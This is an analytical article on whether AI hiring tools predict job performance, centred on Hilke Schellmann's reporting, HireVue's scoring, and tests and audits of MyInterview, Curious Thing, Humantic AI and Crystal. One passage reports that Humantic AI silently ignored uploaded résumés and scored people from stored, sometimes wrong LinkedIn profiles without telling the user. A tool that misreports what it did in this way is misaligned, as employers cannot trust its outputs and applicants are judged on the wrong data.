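# Hilke Schellmann on whether AI hiring tools predict job performance

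## Schellmann's claim and how psychologists judge a hiring test

Hilke Schellmann is an investigative reporter and a professor of journalism at New York University. Her book *The Algorithm* (2024) is about the software employers use to hire, monitor, promote and fire people. The hiring tools it covers include programs that rank résumés, programs that score recorded interviews, and simple computer games that vendors use to infer applicants' traits. Vendors say these tools save recruiters time and find the people who will do the job best. Schellmann accepts that the tools save time, but doubts that anyone has shown they find the best workers.

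Schellmann's reporting began with a chance conversation in Washington in late 2017. A Lyft driver told her that a "robot" had interviewed him for a job as a baggage handler at a local airport, she recalled to Knight Science Journalism. The interview was a phone call in which a recorded voice asked three questions. A few months later, at an AI conference, a speaker who had just left the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces job discrimination law, told her about HireVue, a large company that sold automated video interviews. HireVue's demonstration impressed her at first but later worried her. She began covering the field in earnest in 2018, initially for The Wall Street Journal. For her book, she spoke to more than 200 people, including vendors and whistleblowers, and tried many of the tools herself.

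### What she claims

Schellmann put the claim most precisely in an interview with Publishers Weekly in November 2023, shortly before the book came out. She said an employer saves a great deal of money when a tool picks 50 people from 1,000 applicants. But she said of such tools, "I haven't seen any evidence that they actually pick the most qualified candidates."

This claim is about missing evidence. It is weaker than saying that the tools fail, because a tool that nobody has checked might still work. Schellmann has gone further about particular products, telling Knight Science Journalism that "many" of those she tried do not work as advertised, but she has not said this of all of them. In the same interview, she credited AI with moving some employers away from credentials and towards skills.

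Schellmann does not want to return hiring to unaided recruiters. When the host of the podcast Pioneers of AI asked her whether AI could do better than people, she said she wished she knew, but nobody has run the long-term studies that would settle it. She added that people are not very good at hiring, that training has done little to reduce their biases, and that better technology will have to be the solution. She also recognizes that employers buy the tools because they receive so many applications. By her figures, Google gets about 3 million a year and IBM about 5 million.

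The same volume makes an unchecked tool more worrying than a bad interviewer, who affects only the people he or she meets. Schellmann told The Walrus in 2025, for *Companies Are Outsourcing Job Interviews to AI. What Could Go Wrong*, that a defective résumé screener could discriminate against hundreds of thousands.

Some specialists read the evidence more favourably. In *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, Campion (2025), a management scholar at Purdue University, counted nearly 20 studies in leading journals since 2016 and concluded that machine-learning scores predict job performance at least as well as existing hiring methods. This conflicts with Schellmann's position less than it seems to, because a published study covers one tool in the jobs where the researchers tried it, whereas Schellmann is asking about whatever product an employer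 has bought. Somebody has to validate that product to show whether it works, and psychologists have an established method for doing this.

### How psychologists validate a test

Industrial-organizational (I-O) psychologists study work, including how to select employees. They start with a job analysis, a study of what people in the job do and what they need in order to do it, and then build or choose a test. In the Leading People podcast episode *Could AI Be Screening Out the Talent You Need*, Schellmann described job analysis as slow and costly because the analyst has to repeat it for each kind of job. She said data scientists often skip it and model the people who already hold the position.

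The next step is to choose what the test should predict. Supervisors' ratings are the usual measure of performance. Productivity and staff turnover are common alternatives, and SIOP, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, also mentions absenteeism and accidents in a statement to the EEOC. The choice matters because, if supervisors underrate some of their staff, a test can predict the ratings very well and still be a poor guide to who does good work.

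The test also has to be reliable, meaning that its scores stay consistent when nothing relevant has changed. Psychologists check whether people get similar scores when they take the test twice, whether answers to its questions correlate with one another, and whether different raters agree. An unreliable test cannot be valid, because its scores are mostly random error. Mathematically, a test's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. If two sittings of a test correlate at only 0.25, its correlation with job performance cannot be higher than 0.5, and will normally be far lower. Reliability is not enough, though. A tape measure gives nearly the same height every time, but height doesn't show whether someone would be a good accountant.

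The last step is to measure the test's predictive validity, which is how well scores given before hiring match later job performance. Psychologists express it as a validity coefficient, written r, which is the correlation between the scores and the measure of performance. An r of 0 means that the scores have no linear relationship with performance, and an r of 1 would mean that they have a perfect positive one.

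Researchers can collect the data in two ways. In a predictive study, they test applicants and correlate the scores of those hired with their performance records after some months or years on the job. Ideally the employer ignores the scores when hiring, so that the study can also measure how low scorers perform, but few employers are keen to do this. In a concurrent study, researchers test incumbents, the people who already hold the job, and compare their scores with existing performance records.

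A concurrent study takes weeks instead of years, but its results are easier to misread. Current employees have already passed one round of hiring, and the worst of them may have left. They have learned things on the job that applicants have not, and, unlike applicants, they have little reason to polish their answers. If a machine learning model learned its scoring rule from a group of employees, it will nearly always fit that group well, so the useful figure is the correlation in a new group.

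Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait or skill it claims to measure. A test can have it without predicting anything useful. Campion's review cites several research teams who showed that machine-learning scores agree with people's answers on ordinary personality questionnaires. That is evidence of construct validity, but none of those studies examined job performance. A vendor's claim that a tool "accurately measures personality" may therefore be true without showing that the tool predicts how well someone will do the job.

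The main document in the United States that sets out these requirements is SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* cover tests of every kind. SIOP (2024) said that its Principles apply to all selection procedures, including those that use AI, machine learning or games.

### What counts as a good score

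Validity coefficients in hiring are low by the standards of most sciences. The usual reference is a 2022 reanalysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, which pooled the results of many earlier studies. Structured interviews, in which interviewers ask every applicant the same job-related questions and score the answers on a fixed scale, had the highest validity, at 0.42. Tests of mental ability reached 0.31. Conscientiousness was the best predictor in the Big Five, the most studied model of personality, which also includes openness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Its validity was 0.19, or about 0.25 when the questions were specifically about behaviour at work.

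A buyer can't usefully compare one vendor's corrected validity figure with another's uncorrected one. Campion gives the validity of mental ability tests as about 0.20 uncorrected and 0.40 corrected. Researchers make the corrections because supervisors' ratings are unreliable and because performance data exist only for people who were good enough to be hired, which narrows the range of scores and lowers the correlation. Both corrections are legitimate in principle, but Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for the narrowed range. This is largely why their own figure for mental ability is 0.31.

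Schellmann expresses the weakness of personality tests as a percentage. She told the Super Data Science Podcast in January 2024 that "about 5% or 10%" of success in a job comes from personality, and later said on Leading People that it was 10% "on a good day". Percentages like these normally refer to the share of variance explained, meaning how much of the variation in people's performance goes along with variation in their scores. That share is the square of r, so 5% corresponds to an r of about 0.22 and 10% to about 0.32.

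Her remark fits the 2022 figures well. It slightly overstates what a test of any single trait can predict, since 0.19 squared is less than 4%, although a good combination of traits can do better. Her conclusion on Leading People, that the other 90% of how people act at work has nothing to do with personality, is less well supported. The figure describes how well personality *tests* predict *measured* performance, and both are imperfect, so some of that 90% could be personality that the questionnaire missed or good work that the supervisor didn't notice.

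Shares of variance also make every hiring method look weak. A structured interview, with an r of 0.42, explains only about 18% of the variance in job performance. But a modest r can help an employer a lot when there are many applicants to choose from. Suppose half of all applicants would do well in a job, and scores and performance both follow a bell curve. Hiring at random would then give 50% good hires. With an r of 0.3, hiring only from the top-scoring half raises that share to about 60% (1/2 + arcsin(r)/π), and hiring only from the top tenth raises it to about 71%.

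| Validity coefficient (r) | Good hires from the top-scoring half | Good hires from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 71% |
| 0.42 | 64% | 79% |

In Schellmann's example, an employer picks 50 people from 1,000 applicants. On the same assumptions, a tool with an r of 0.3 would give the employer about 37 good hires, compared with 25 for a tool with an r of 0. Both tools would save recruiters the same amount of time, so an employer who looks only at the savings cannot tell which is better.

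### Why a bias check does not settle the matter

United States law requires employers to show that a hiring test is valid only in some cases. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several federal agencies adopted in 1978, an employer must produce evidence of validity when a selection procedure has an adverse impact, meaning that it selects people of some race, sex or ethnic group at a substantially lower rate than others. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* states that employers have no such duty without adverse impact, though it calls validation "desirable". The duty is limited in this way because the agencies wrote the Guidelines to enforce the law against discrimination, not to protect employers from buying useless tests.

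The agencies use the four-fifths rule to decide what counts as substantially lower. The rule flags possible discrimination when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. In the EEOC's example, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%). The Black applicants' rate is half the white applicants' rate, which points to adverse impact, and the employer would need to show that the procedure is valid or justify it in some other lawful way. If the employer had hired 20 of the Black applicants, their rate would have been 50%, or 83% of the white applicants' rate, and in most cases nobody would have asked for a validity study.

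A program that picked applicants by lottery would have a validity coefficient of zero, but given enough applicants it would select every group at about the same rate and pass the four-fifths rule. So when a vendor reports that a tool has passed a bias audit, the employer learns about selection rates but not whether the people selected will do the job well. Compliance is even weaker evidence that a tool predicts performance when the tool handles only one stage of hiring, because the agencies look first at the whole process. If the final hires show no adverse impact, the employer usually doesn't have to validate the separate steps.

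Even this partial demand for proof is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal opinions to the US executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, under the opinion's approach the law would presume that procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related, so employers would rarely have to prove it. The EEOC has since moved to withdraw its part of the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027.

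Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an analysis from an employment law firm, points out that employers will remain liable for unequal outcomes after the Guidelines are gone. A rejected applicant could still sue over a tool that screens out one group more than another, and an employer with a sound validity study would be much better able to defend the tool.

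## HireVue's scoring of faces, voices and words

HireVue is a Utah company that sells software for one-way video interviews, in which candidates record answers to preset questions. In 2014 it began offering employers automated scores for these recordings, based on candidates' faces, voices and words. *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (Harwell, 2019) reported that by late 2019 more than 100 employers, including Hilton and Unilever, used the scores, and the software had analysed more than a million job seekers. HireVue has since stopped analysing faces and voices and now scores only candidates' words.

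### How the original system worked

HireVue tailored the system to each job by using people who already held it. Loren Larsen, the company's chief technology officer, told Harwell that these employees, who ranged from high to low achievers, took the same video assessment as candidates. HireVue then matched their recordings with their past performance, such as how well they had met sales quotas or how quickly they had resolved customers' calls. The software learned which features of a recording were associated with good results.

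A candidate then answered about six questions in half an hour. The software measured tone of voice, choice of words and facial movements such as a smile or a furrowed brow. Nathan Mondragon, HireVue's chief I-O psychologist, said that one interview could yield up to 500,000 data points and that facial movements could make up 29% of the score. In effect, candidates scored well if they looked and sounded like the employees who had performed well.

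Employers received a report on each candidate that covered traits such as "willingness to learn" and "personal stability" and placed the candidate in a high, medium or low tier for likelihood of success. Employers could still pursue people in the bottom tier, but several told Harwell that they mostly focused on those the system ranked highly.

The advantage of this design was that HireVue was trying to predict recorded performance rather than recruiters' impressions. Its weakness was that it used so many measurements. Suppose a company measures 1,000 features in 200 employees, and none of the features is related to performance. By the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, about 50 of them will still appear to be. This is why it matters how well a model predicts performance in a new group.

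### What HireVue offered as evidence

Mondragon told Harwell that human interviewers are inconsistent, but that AI can process the same information "without bias". Larsen said the science supported him. He called recruiters' thinking the "ultimate black box" and said the system was more objective than they were.

The results that customers reported concerned the speed, cost and diversity of hiring, not how well the new employees did their jobs. Hilton said its average hiring time had fallen from six weeks to five days. Unilever credited HireVue with saving 100,000 hours of interviewing and about $1 million a year, and with raising what it called "diversity hires" by about 16%.

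HireVue's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), wrote in *Industry leadership* that the company continuously validated and tested its models. But in 2019 outsiders had no way to confirm this. HireVue had declined to open the system to an independent audit, though Larsen said it was looking into using one. The company did not disclose its algorithms, in order to protect its trade secrets, and it did not always know how the system had picked out a "future top performer".

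### Schellmann's two objections

On the Super Data Science Podcast, Schellmann argued against scoring faces, partly because an expression does not reliably reveal a feeling. Software can detect her smile and infer that she is happy, but in job interviews she has often forced a smile because she was nervous.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a neuroscientist who studies emotion, provides the main scientific support for this. She led a team of senior scientists who assessed more than 1,000 published papers on whether faces show universal expressions of emotion and how well algorithms can interpret them. They found that software had become good at detecting facial movements but was still poor at inferring what they meant, partly because people in different cultures show emotion differently. Barrett told Harwell that software might classify a scowl as anger, when people also scowl because they are concentrating,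 confused or "have gas".

Schellmann also objects that nobody has established which expressions in an interview are associated with good work in a given job. The best customer service staff don't necessarily smile most in an interview, even though they may need to smile at customers. She said that for teachers, we don't know what expressions to look for at all.

HireVue denied that it was reading people's inner states from their manner. Zuloaga told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that it was wrong to think "the way you talk" was "telling us who you are", and that such a model would be "horrible". A reasonable argument for this position is that a model predicting sales figures directly from facial movements doesn't have to infer what anyone feels. If people who smile more in the interview do sell more, the model can treat forced and happy smiles the same way.

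However, HireVue had encouraged the other interpretation. On its *Consumer Cases* page, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, quotes HireVue as saying that it collected data on candidates' "emotions". Harwell also reported that the software used facial movements to judge how excited someone seemed about a task. Barrett's findings count against any product that judges emotions from facial movements.

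The argument also doesn't address Schellmann's other objection. If the model doesn't depend on a theory of emotion, the only reason to trust it is evidence that the same facial movements predict performance in that job. HireVue's method could in principle have produced such evidence for each job, but the company had not shown outsiders any.

### The comparison with pseudoscience

Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson class HireVue's facial analysis as "physiognomic AI", the term they use for software that revives the kind of inference made in physiognomy and phrenology. Physiognomy is the old belief that a person's character shows in the face and body. Phrenology, which grew out of the German physiologist Franz Josef Gall's work around 1800, held that bumps on the skull reveal mental abilities and character traits.

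Much of the strongest language comes from people other than Schellmann. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, called HireVue's system "pseudoscience" in Harwell's report. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Selinger's (2024) review of Schellmann's book, uses the same word for physiognomic AI in general and says that Schellmann agrees with Stark and Hutson. Schellmann was milder on the Super Data Science Podcast, saying "there isn't a lot of sound science underneath here".

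Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth of the University of Cambridge, who wrote *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (2022), described such tools as "automated pseudoscience". They worked with Cambridge students on a program that rated personality from a picture of a face, and found that changing the lighting, background or clothing changed the ratings. A commercial tool that behaved like this would be too unreliable to use. But the students' program was a demonstration, and its faults do not prove that HireVue's software shared them.

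The comparison with HireVue is imperfect, because Gall looked at the shape of the skull, which people cannot change, while HireVue measured what people did as they answered questions about work. That behaviour could well give some information about how they would do the job. Zuloaga told SHRM that facial movements correlated with job performance in certain customer-facing roles.

A model doesn't need a theory to predict. Employers would have good reason to use a score that picked out better workers year after year, even if nobody could explain why. Phrenology had a theory and still failed, because skull bumps do not predict character. HireVue's scoring should therefore be judged by whether its predictions held for new people.

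Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, would want more than a statistical test. They argue that auditors should also examine the assumptions behind a tool, because a program can work "as intended" even when the intention rests on a false idea about people. One practical reason to agree is that a theory helps to show when a correlation will carry over to new circumstances. HireVue's model had to carry over from employees to candidates, who had more reason to try to impress. Nicolette Vartuli, a student who told Harwell about her interview for an investment banking job, had researched the system and made sure to smile "often and wide". If enough candidates do the same, smiling will stop distinguishing good workers from bad ones, even if it once did.

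### The complaint and the withdrawals

In November 2019 EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. EPIC (2019) accused HireVue of falsely denying that it used facial recognition and of failing to meet baseline standards for AI decisions. Schellmann is closer to HireVue on the first point. She says the software was not technically facial recognition because it analysed expressions without identifying whose face it was. The charge most relevant to prediction, as EPIC (2021) later summarized it, was that HireVue's claims to measure traits such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence" were unproven.

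HireVue stopped using facial analysis in new assessments in early 2020 and announced this in January 2021. It said software had become much better at analysing language, so facial analysis no longer added much. Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive, said the extra value "wasn't worth it" given people's concerns about bias.

Kahn (2021) reports in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* that, according to Zuloaga, nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and only 4% even in jobs with a lot of customer contact. If these are shares of the variance that the model explained, removing the nonverbal data would have lowered a validity coefficient of 0.30 to about 0.29 where it contributed 4%, and would hardly have changed it where it contributed 0.25%.

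Mondragon's 29% was the share of a candidate's score that could come from the face, while Zuloaga's numbers measured how much worse the predictions would be without nonverbal data. Both can be true if the face mostly duplicated the words, and Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely". Even so, this is damaging to the original product, because nearly a third of some people's scores could come from a measurement that, by HireVue's later account, was almost useless for predicting who would do the job well.

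HireVue kept analyzing voices a little longer. In February 2021 Zuloaga said that pauses and tone were small factors in the model and that HireVue was reviewing them for bias. The company dropped them later that year. According to Selinger, it acknowledged that its internal research had found they did not offer "much additional predictive value".

HireVue also published two audits in 2021. O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing examined one ready-made assessment for early-career candidates and concluded that it worked as advertised "with regard to fairness and bias issues", which are separate from predicting performance. The more relevant audit, by Landers Workforce Science, examined how HireVue applied I-O psychology. It concluded, in a passage that HireVue (2021) quoted, that the company "reaches or exceeds industry standards" for creating high-stakes assessments. HireVue had hired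 Landers, whose favourable judgement concerns the company's methods. Validity studies are still needed to establish whether the resulting scores predict performance.

### Evidence for scoring words

The case for HireVue's present approach is much stronger than for its old one. The most direct study is *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (2024), by Joshua Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, several of whom worked for HireVue. They built models to score competencies from recorded answers and tested them on samples from five organizations. The average validity coefficient was 0.24 before statistical correction. When people took the assessment twice, their scores correlated at 0.72 on average, which is respectable reliability.

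Campion reports that the research used supervisors' ratings to measure the performance of employees in call centres and maintenance. He considers the result comparable to that of mental ability tests. With an r of 0.24, an employer who hired from the top-scoring half would get about 58% good hires instead of 50%, on the assumptions behind the table in the previous section. This is the kind of evidence that Schellmann said she had not seen. It comes from people with a commercial interest in the answer, though they published it in a leading journal, where other psychologists could examine their methods.

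Campion's broader review also covers studies in which machine learning scored written answers and work exercises, and in some of them the scores predicted supervisors' ratings or staff turnover. He also often cites the finding that the software agrees with human raters about as well as they agree with each other. This is useful to an employer who wants to save recruiters' time, but it shows little about job performance, because software that copies recruiters will also copy their mistakes.

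Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), economists with no stated tie to a vendor, ran a more independent test in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. They advertised real technology jobs in the United States and put applicants through one-way interviews on a major commercial platform, which they do not name. The platform's AI read only the transcripts. Its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews, so it learned to reproduce expert judgement, whereas HireVue's original system learned to match employees' performance records. Four professional recruiters scored the same 1,019 interviews. About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn.

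The table shows how much the chance of each outcome rose, in percentage points, when an applicant's score was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome on LinkedIn | AI score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Moved from unemployment into work | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 |

The AI did better on all three, but its predictions were still weak, with implied correlations of only about 0.12 to 0.16. When the researchers compared the AI directly with the recruiters, the difference was clear for seniority and only marginally significant for the other two outcomes. Seniority was also the only outcome they had not registered in advance, and some applicants may have held their senior titles before the interview.

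A bigger problem is that none of these outcomes is job performance. People who are good at interviews tend to get jobs, so an interview score could predict who finds work elsewhere without predicting how well they do it. The comparison with recruiters is more informative. The AI may have outperformed them mainly because it was more consistent. The recruiters seem to have let the first answer influence how they scored the rest. Their scores for later questions correlated above 0.80 with their score for the first, compared with roughly 0.5 for the AI. Their scores also became less predictive as the day went on.

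An employer who adopts such a tool may lose applicants before it scores them. In the same experiment, only 40% of applicants completed a one-way interview, compared with 68% who took part in a live online one. Those who dropped out included well-qualified applicants, whom the employer can't hire however valid the tool's scores are.

Schellmann points out that the software scores words from a transcript, and that transcription programs have made more mistakes with some accents, dialects and speech impairments. Those mistakes would make those speakers' scores less accurate. Campion warns that candidates can now use AI to write their answers. A study of people who answered unaided may overstate how well the same software works on candidates reading a chatbot's script.

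### An experiment with AI interviewers

The largest experiment on automated interviews is Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). An AI held a spoken conversation with each applicant and asked follow-up questions, but human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The experiment therefore tests a different way of collecting information and does not directly test whether an algorithm can judge the answers.

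The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, on about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. Everyone who completed the interview stage then took a standardized test of language and analytical skills. Recruiters reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer.

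Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% received offers, compared with 8.70% of those who spoke to a person. The AI group was also 17% more likely to get a job and stay in it for at least a month, but much of that difference is because more of them got offers. Among applicants who accepted an offer, the AI group was 6% more likely to be employed a month later, which is a better guide to whether recruiters chose well.

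The most likely explanation is again consistency. The AI covered more of the required topics on average, and its interviews contained more of the kinds of exchange that recruiters associate with a good candidate. This fits the high validity of structured interviews. AI-led interviews may also have made recruiters more generous, since recruiters gave more medium scores and fewer low ones, but there is no sign in the retention figures that they hired worse people.

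One month is a short time to judge an employee. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a newer version of the paper, also reports that productivity, the measure closest to job performance, did not decline among workers hired after AI-led interviews. The gains were in how many people the firm hired and how many of them stayed.

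## Her tests of interview and personality tools

Outsiders could not inspect HireVue's models, but Schellmann could test some other vendors' software by playing both employer and applicant. In July 2021 she and Sheridan Wall published *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* in MIT Technology Review, covering MyInterview and Curious Thing. They posted a fake job for an office administrator and researcher, then selected the traits they wanted in a candidate. On MyInterview they chose characteristics such as attention to detail and ranked them by importance, and on Curious Thing they chose humility, adaptability and resilience. Schellmann then applied for the job, first with sensible answers and later with deliberately bad ones.

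### Good scores for bad answers

MyInterview ran one-way video interviews. It needed as little as thirty seconds of speech to produce a Big Five personality profile and a "match score" for how well the candidate fitted the role. Schellmann extended the experiment for her book, and Selinger gives all six scores in his review.

| What MyInterview recorded | Match score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary answers for the office job | 83% |
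| Answers aimed at a journalism job | 82% |
| "I love teamwork", repeated for every question | 71% |
| A Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, read in German | 73% |
| The same entry, read in Chinese by a graduate student | 80% |
| An AI-generated voice | 79% |

Schellmann's German reading put her in the top half of the people the reporters had asked to apply. MyInterview's software transcribed her German as if it were English, producing nonsense that began, "So humidity is desk a beat-up."

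Clayton Donnelly, an I-O psychologist working with MyInterview, explained that the program had drawn her personality traits from her voice, not from the content of her answers. Fred Oswald, who teaches I-O psychology at Rice University, did not think this was any better. "We really can't use intonation as data for hiring," he told MIT Technology Review, adding that it did not seem fair, reliable or valid.

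Donnelly's explanation makes some of the scores look less strange. A personality test should give the same person the same result whatever she talks about, so Schellmann's scores of 83% and 82% for two sets of answers could be a sign of consistency. But she also scored as low as 71%, while a different person speaking Chinese scored 80% and a synthetic voice, which has no personality to measure, scored 79%.

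When Selinger later pressed MyInterview through its customer chat, a sales representative gave a different account, saying the company did not use voice analysis to infer traits such as enthusiasm and extraversion. HireVue had dropped voice analysis in 2021, and MyInterview may have done the same. If the program now relies on words, Oswald's objection no longer applies, but the program needs a way to detect transcripts that make no sense.

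Oswald also doubted that software could measure personality through open-ended questions, which is why many personality tests give people fixed options. The evidence on this is more favourable to the vendors. Jinyan Fan, a psychologist at Auburn University, told the university that he was very surprised when an old college friend who had co-founded the chatbot company Juji said its software could infer personality from a conversation. Fan asked for evidence, then studied the system himself and found that its scores agreed well with those from ordinary questionnaires. So software may be able to infer personality from free conversation, but that doesn't justify a program that gives gibberish a good score.

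Curious Thing conducted its interviews by phone and also rated candidates' English. In *Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI that control your next job* (Welcome to the Jungle, 2024), Schellmann said the company marketed the tool to Western companies hiring call centre staff in the Global South, for whom good English was one of the main requirements. She scored 8.5 out of 9 when she answered in English. She then answered every question by reading a Wikipedia entry in German and got 6 out of 9, and she got 6 again when she repeated the German interview.

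The repeated 6 shows that a test can be consistent without being valid. It is a clearer failure than any of the MyInterview scores, because a person who speaks no English in an English test should get the lowest mark, while nobody knows what Schellmann's true "match" with a fictional job would be. Vendors had told her that if their software couldn't decipher someone's speech, the employer would get an error message and could arrange another kind of interview, but here the employer would have received a passable score.

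Han Xu, Curious Thing's co-founder and chief technology officer, replied that nobody had tested the system in German before and called the result an "extremely valuable data point". The reply suggests that the company was selling an English test without checking how it scored people who spoke another language.

Other reporters had found a similar problem with Retorio, a German video interview tool that also draws on the Big Five. In February 2021, Bavarian Public Broadcasting reported that Retorio's assessments changed when candidates wore glasses or sat in front of a different background. Christoph Hohenberger, Retorio's managing director, said he did not know the details of the journalists' method, and that the software was "an assisting tool", not an automatic filter. Human review limits the damage from a bad score only if recruiters can tell that the score is bad, and they can't see from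 a personality score that glasses changed it.

### What a few trials can show

Schellmann told Welcome to the Jungle that her tests were not "comprehensive or academic". Each MyInterview score came from a single recording, so her tests can't separate the effect of the answers from ordinary variation between attempts. The drop from 83% to 71% is also hard to judge without knowing how widely real applicants' scores vary. If nearly everyone scores between 70% and 85%, the program penalized "I love teamwork" quite heavily.

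A more general objection to tests with absurd input is that a tool that handles nonsense badly could still rank serious answers well, and real candidates seldom recite Wikipedia in German. This is a fair defence of MyInterview against the German and Chinese readings, but a weaker one against the journalism answers, which a real applicant might give. It doesn't help Curious Thing much, because an English test is supposed to distinguish English speakers from people who can't speak English.

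The trials show that scores could stay high when the answers had almost no relevant content. That is good evidence against a vendor's claim about what a score measures, and one clear counterexample can be enough. The trials can't produce a validity coefficient, which would require a predictive study of real applicants. Schellmann says that she has offered to run long-term studies of this kind with vendors and that none has agreed.

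### The audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

Schellmann also took part in a more systematic test with six colleagues at New York University. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two programs that infer an applicant's personality from a résumé or social media profile. Humantic AI said that Apple, PayPal and McKinsey used its product, and Crystal claimed 90% of Fortune 500 companies as users. Neither vendor separated customers who used its product for hiring from those who used it for other purposes, such as sales.

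The audit team tested whether a person's scores stay the same when the file format changes, when the program reads a LinkedIn profile instead of a résumé, and when time passes, as the vendors themselves had to assume. They collected material from 94 graduate students, ran two versions of it through each program, and correlated the two sets of scores. They didn't test whether personality predicts job performance, or whether anyone can measure personality at all.

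They took their standard for how high the correlations should be from a psychometrics textbook by Nunnally and Bernstein. Nunnally and Bernstein accept a reliability of 0.80 for comparing groups, but call 0.90 the "bare minimum" for decisions about individuals and recommend 0.95. In the table, "stable" means that every trait reached 0.90 and that no trait's scores shifted significantly up or down.

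| What differed between the two runs | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, second run immediately after the first | Stable | Stable |
| Same input, 31 days later | Stable | Unstable |
| Résumé as PDF or as plain text | Unstable | Stable |
| Résumé with or without a LinkedIn link | Not tested | Unstable |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | Unstable | Unstable |
| The person's LinkedIn profile at two dates | Unstable | Unstable |
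| The person's Twitter feed at two dates | Not applicable | Stable |

Some of these failures are much more serious than others. Crystal failed on file format because the correlation between PDF and plain-text scores fell to 0.822 on one trait. A résumé's file format should make no difference, but 0.822 is close to the standard and would reduce the test's validity only slightly.

Crystal's scores were much less consistent between sources. Its scores from résumés and from LinkedIn profiles correlated at only 0.233 to 0.526, depending on the trait, so an employer who used résumés would rank the same applicants very differently from one who used LinkedIn.

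Humantic's scores for résumés with and without a LinkedIn link correlated at 0.077 to 0.688. Rhea and colleagues found a likely reason. When a résumé contained both an email address and a LinkedIn link, Humantic stored the connection between them and then ignored the résumé when it calculated the personality score, without telling the user. The stored connection was sometimes wrong, so an employer could upload one person's résumé and receive a score based on the wrong LinkedIn profile.

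Low reliability weakens prediction even when the trait matters. Suppose a trait, measured perfectly, would correlate at 0.30 with job performance. In the standard theory, the correlation between test scores and performance is 0.30 multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. That gives about 0.28 for a reliability of 0.90, but about 0.14 for 0.233, the lowest of Crystal's figures. On the assumptions used earlier for good hires, hiring at random gives 50% good hires. Choosing from the top-scoring half would raise that to 59% with the more reliable test but only to 55% with the less reliable one, which is about half the benefit.

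This calculation treats the résumé and the LinkedIn profile as equally good sources. If one is much better than the other, an employer who used only that one would lose less. The audit can't show which, if either, is better, because it had no independent measure of the students' personalities.

The sample was also narrow. Graduate students are alike in many ways, which tends to lower correlations, so a more varied group might have produced higher ones. Some paired runs took place at different times, so a software update between them could have changed the scores. This is a bigger problem for the Humantic results, since Humantic's scores changed over 31 days and Crystal's did not. The team refused Humantic's offer to collaborate, which kept the audit independent but meant the auditors had to infer from the outputs what the software was doing.

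The audit had no data on job performance, so it could not estimate how well the scores predict it. It did find that the scores were too unstable to count as valid measurements. Julia Stoyanovich, one of the auditors, judged the tools by the vendors' own assumptions, saying in ADM+S Centre's *AI personality tests for hiring are here. Now what?* (2024) that they "do not live up to their own expectations".

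Schellmann got a similar result in an informal trial with Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, an I-O psychologist whom she describes as an AI enthusiast. They ran their own LinkedIn and Twitter (now X) feeds through several personality tools. For each of them, one tool produced almost opposite personality profiles from the two feeds. She pointed out that personality may change over months or years but not within minutes.

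People probably behave differently on LinkedIn, where they write for employers, than on X, so the score partly describes the platform. Neither feed is an obvious guide to what someone will be like at work, which is what an employer wants to know. The trial had only two subjects, but the audit found the same kind of disagreement between sources in a much larger group.

### DiSC and what the vendors sell now

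Both programs report scores on DiSC, a commercial model with four traits: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Its publisher advises employers not to use it for screening applicants. The publisher's reason, according to SHRM's *The Role of Personality Tests in Modern Recruiting Strategies*, is that DiSC doesn't measure "a specific skill, aptitude or factor specific to any position". According to UMass Lowell's *Assessments in Hiring* (2024), the publisher recognizes that some employers use DiSC in hiring anyway and advises them on how to do so appropriately. The publisher sells a separate test, PXT Select, for selection.

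The publisher's warning is about a questionnaire that people fill in themselves. Software that estimates the same four traits from a résumé has that weakness too, and its estimates may also be wrong.

Humantic AI has since switched to selling mainly to sales teams, where a wrong personality profile may lose a sale but won't lose an applicant a job. Its *The GTM AI For Complex Tech Sales* advertises profiles of potential buyers, still with DiSC-style scores. The company does not appear to have answered the audit in public.

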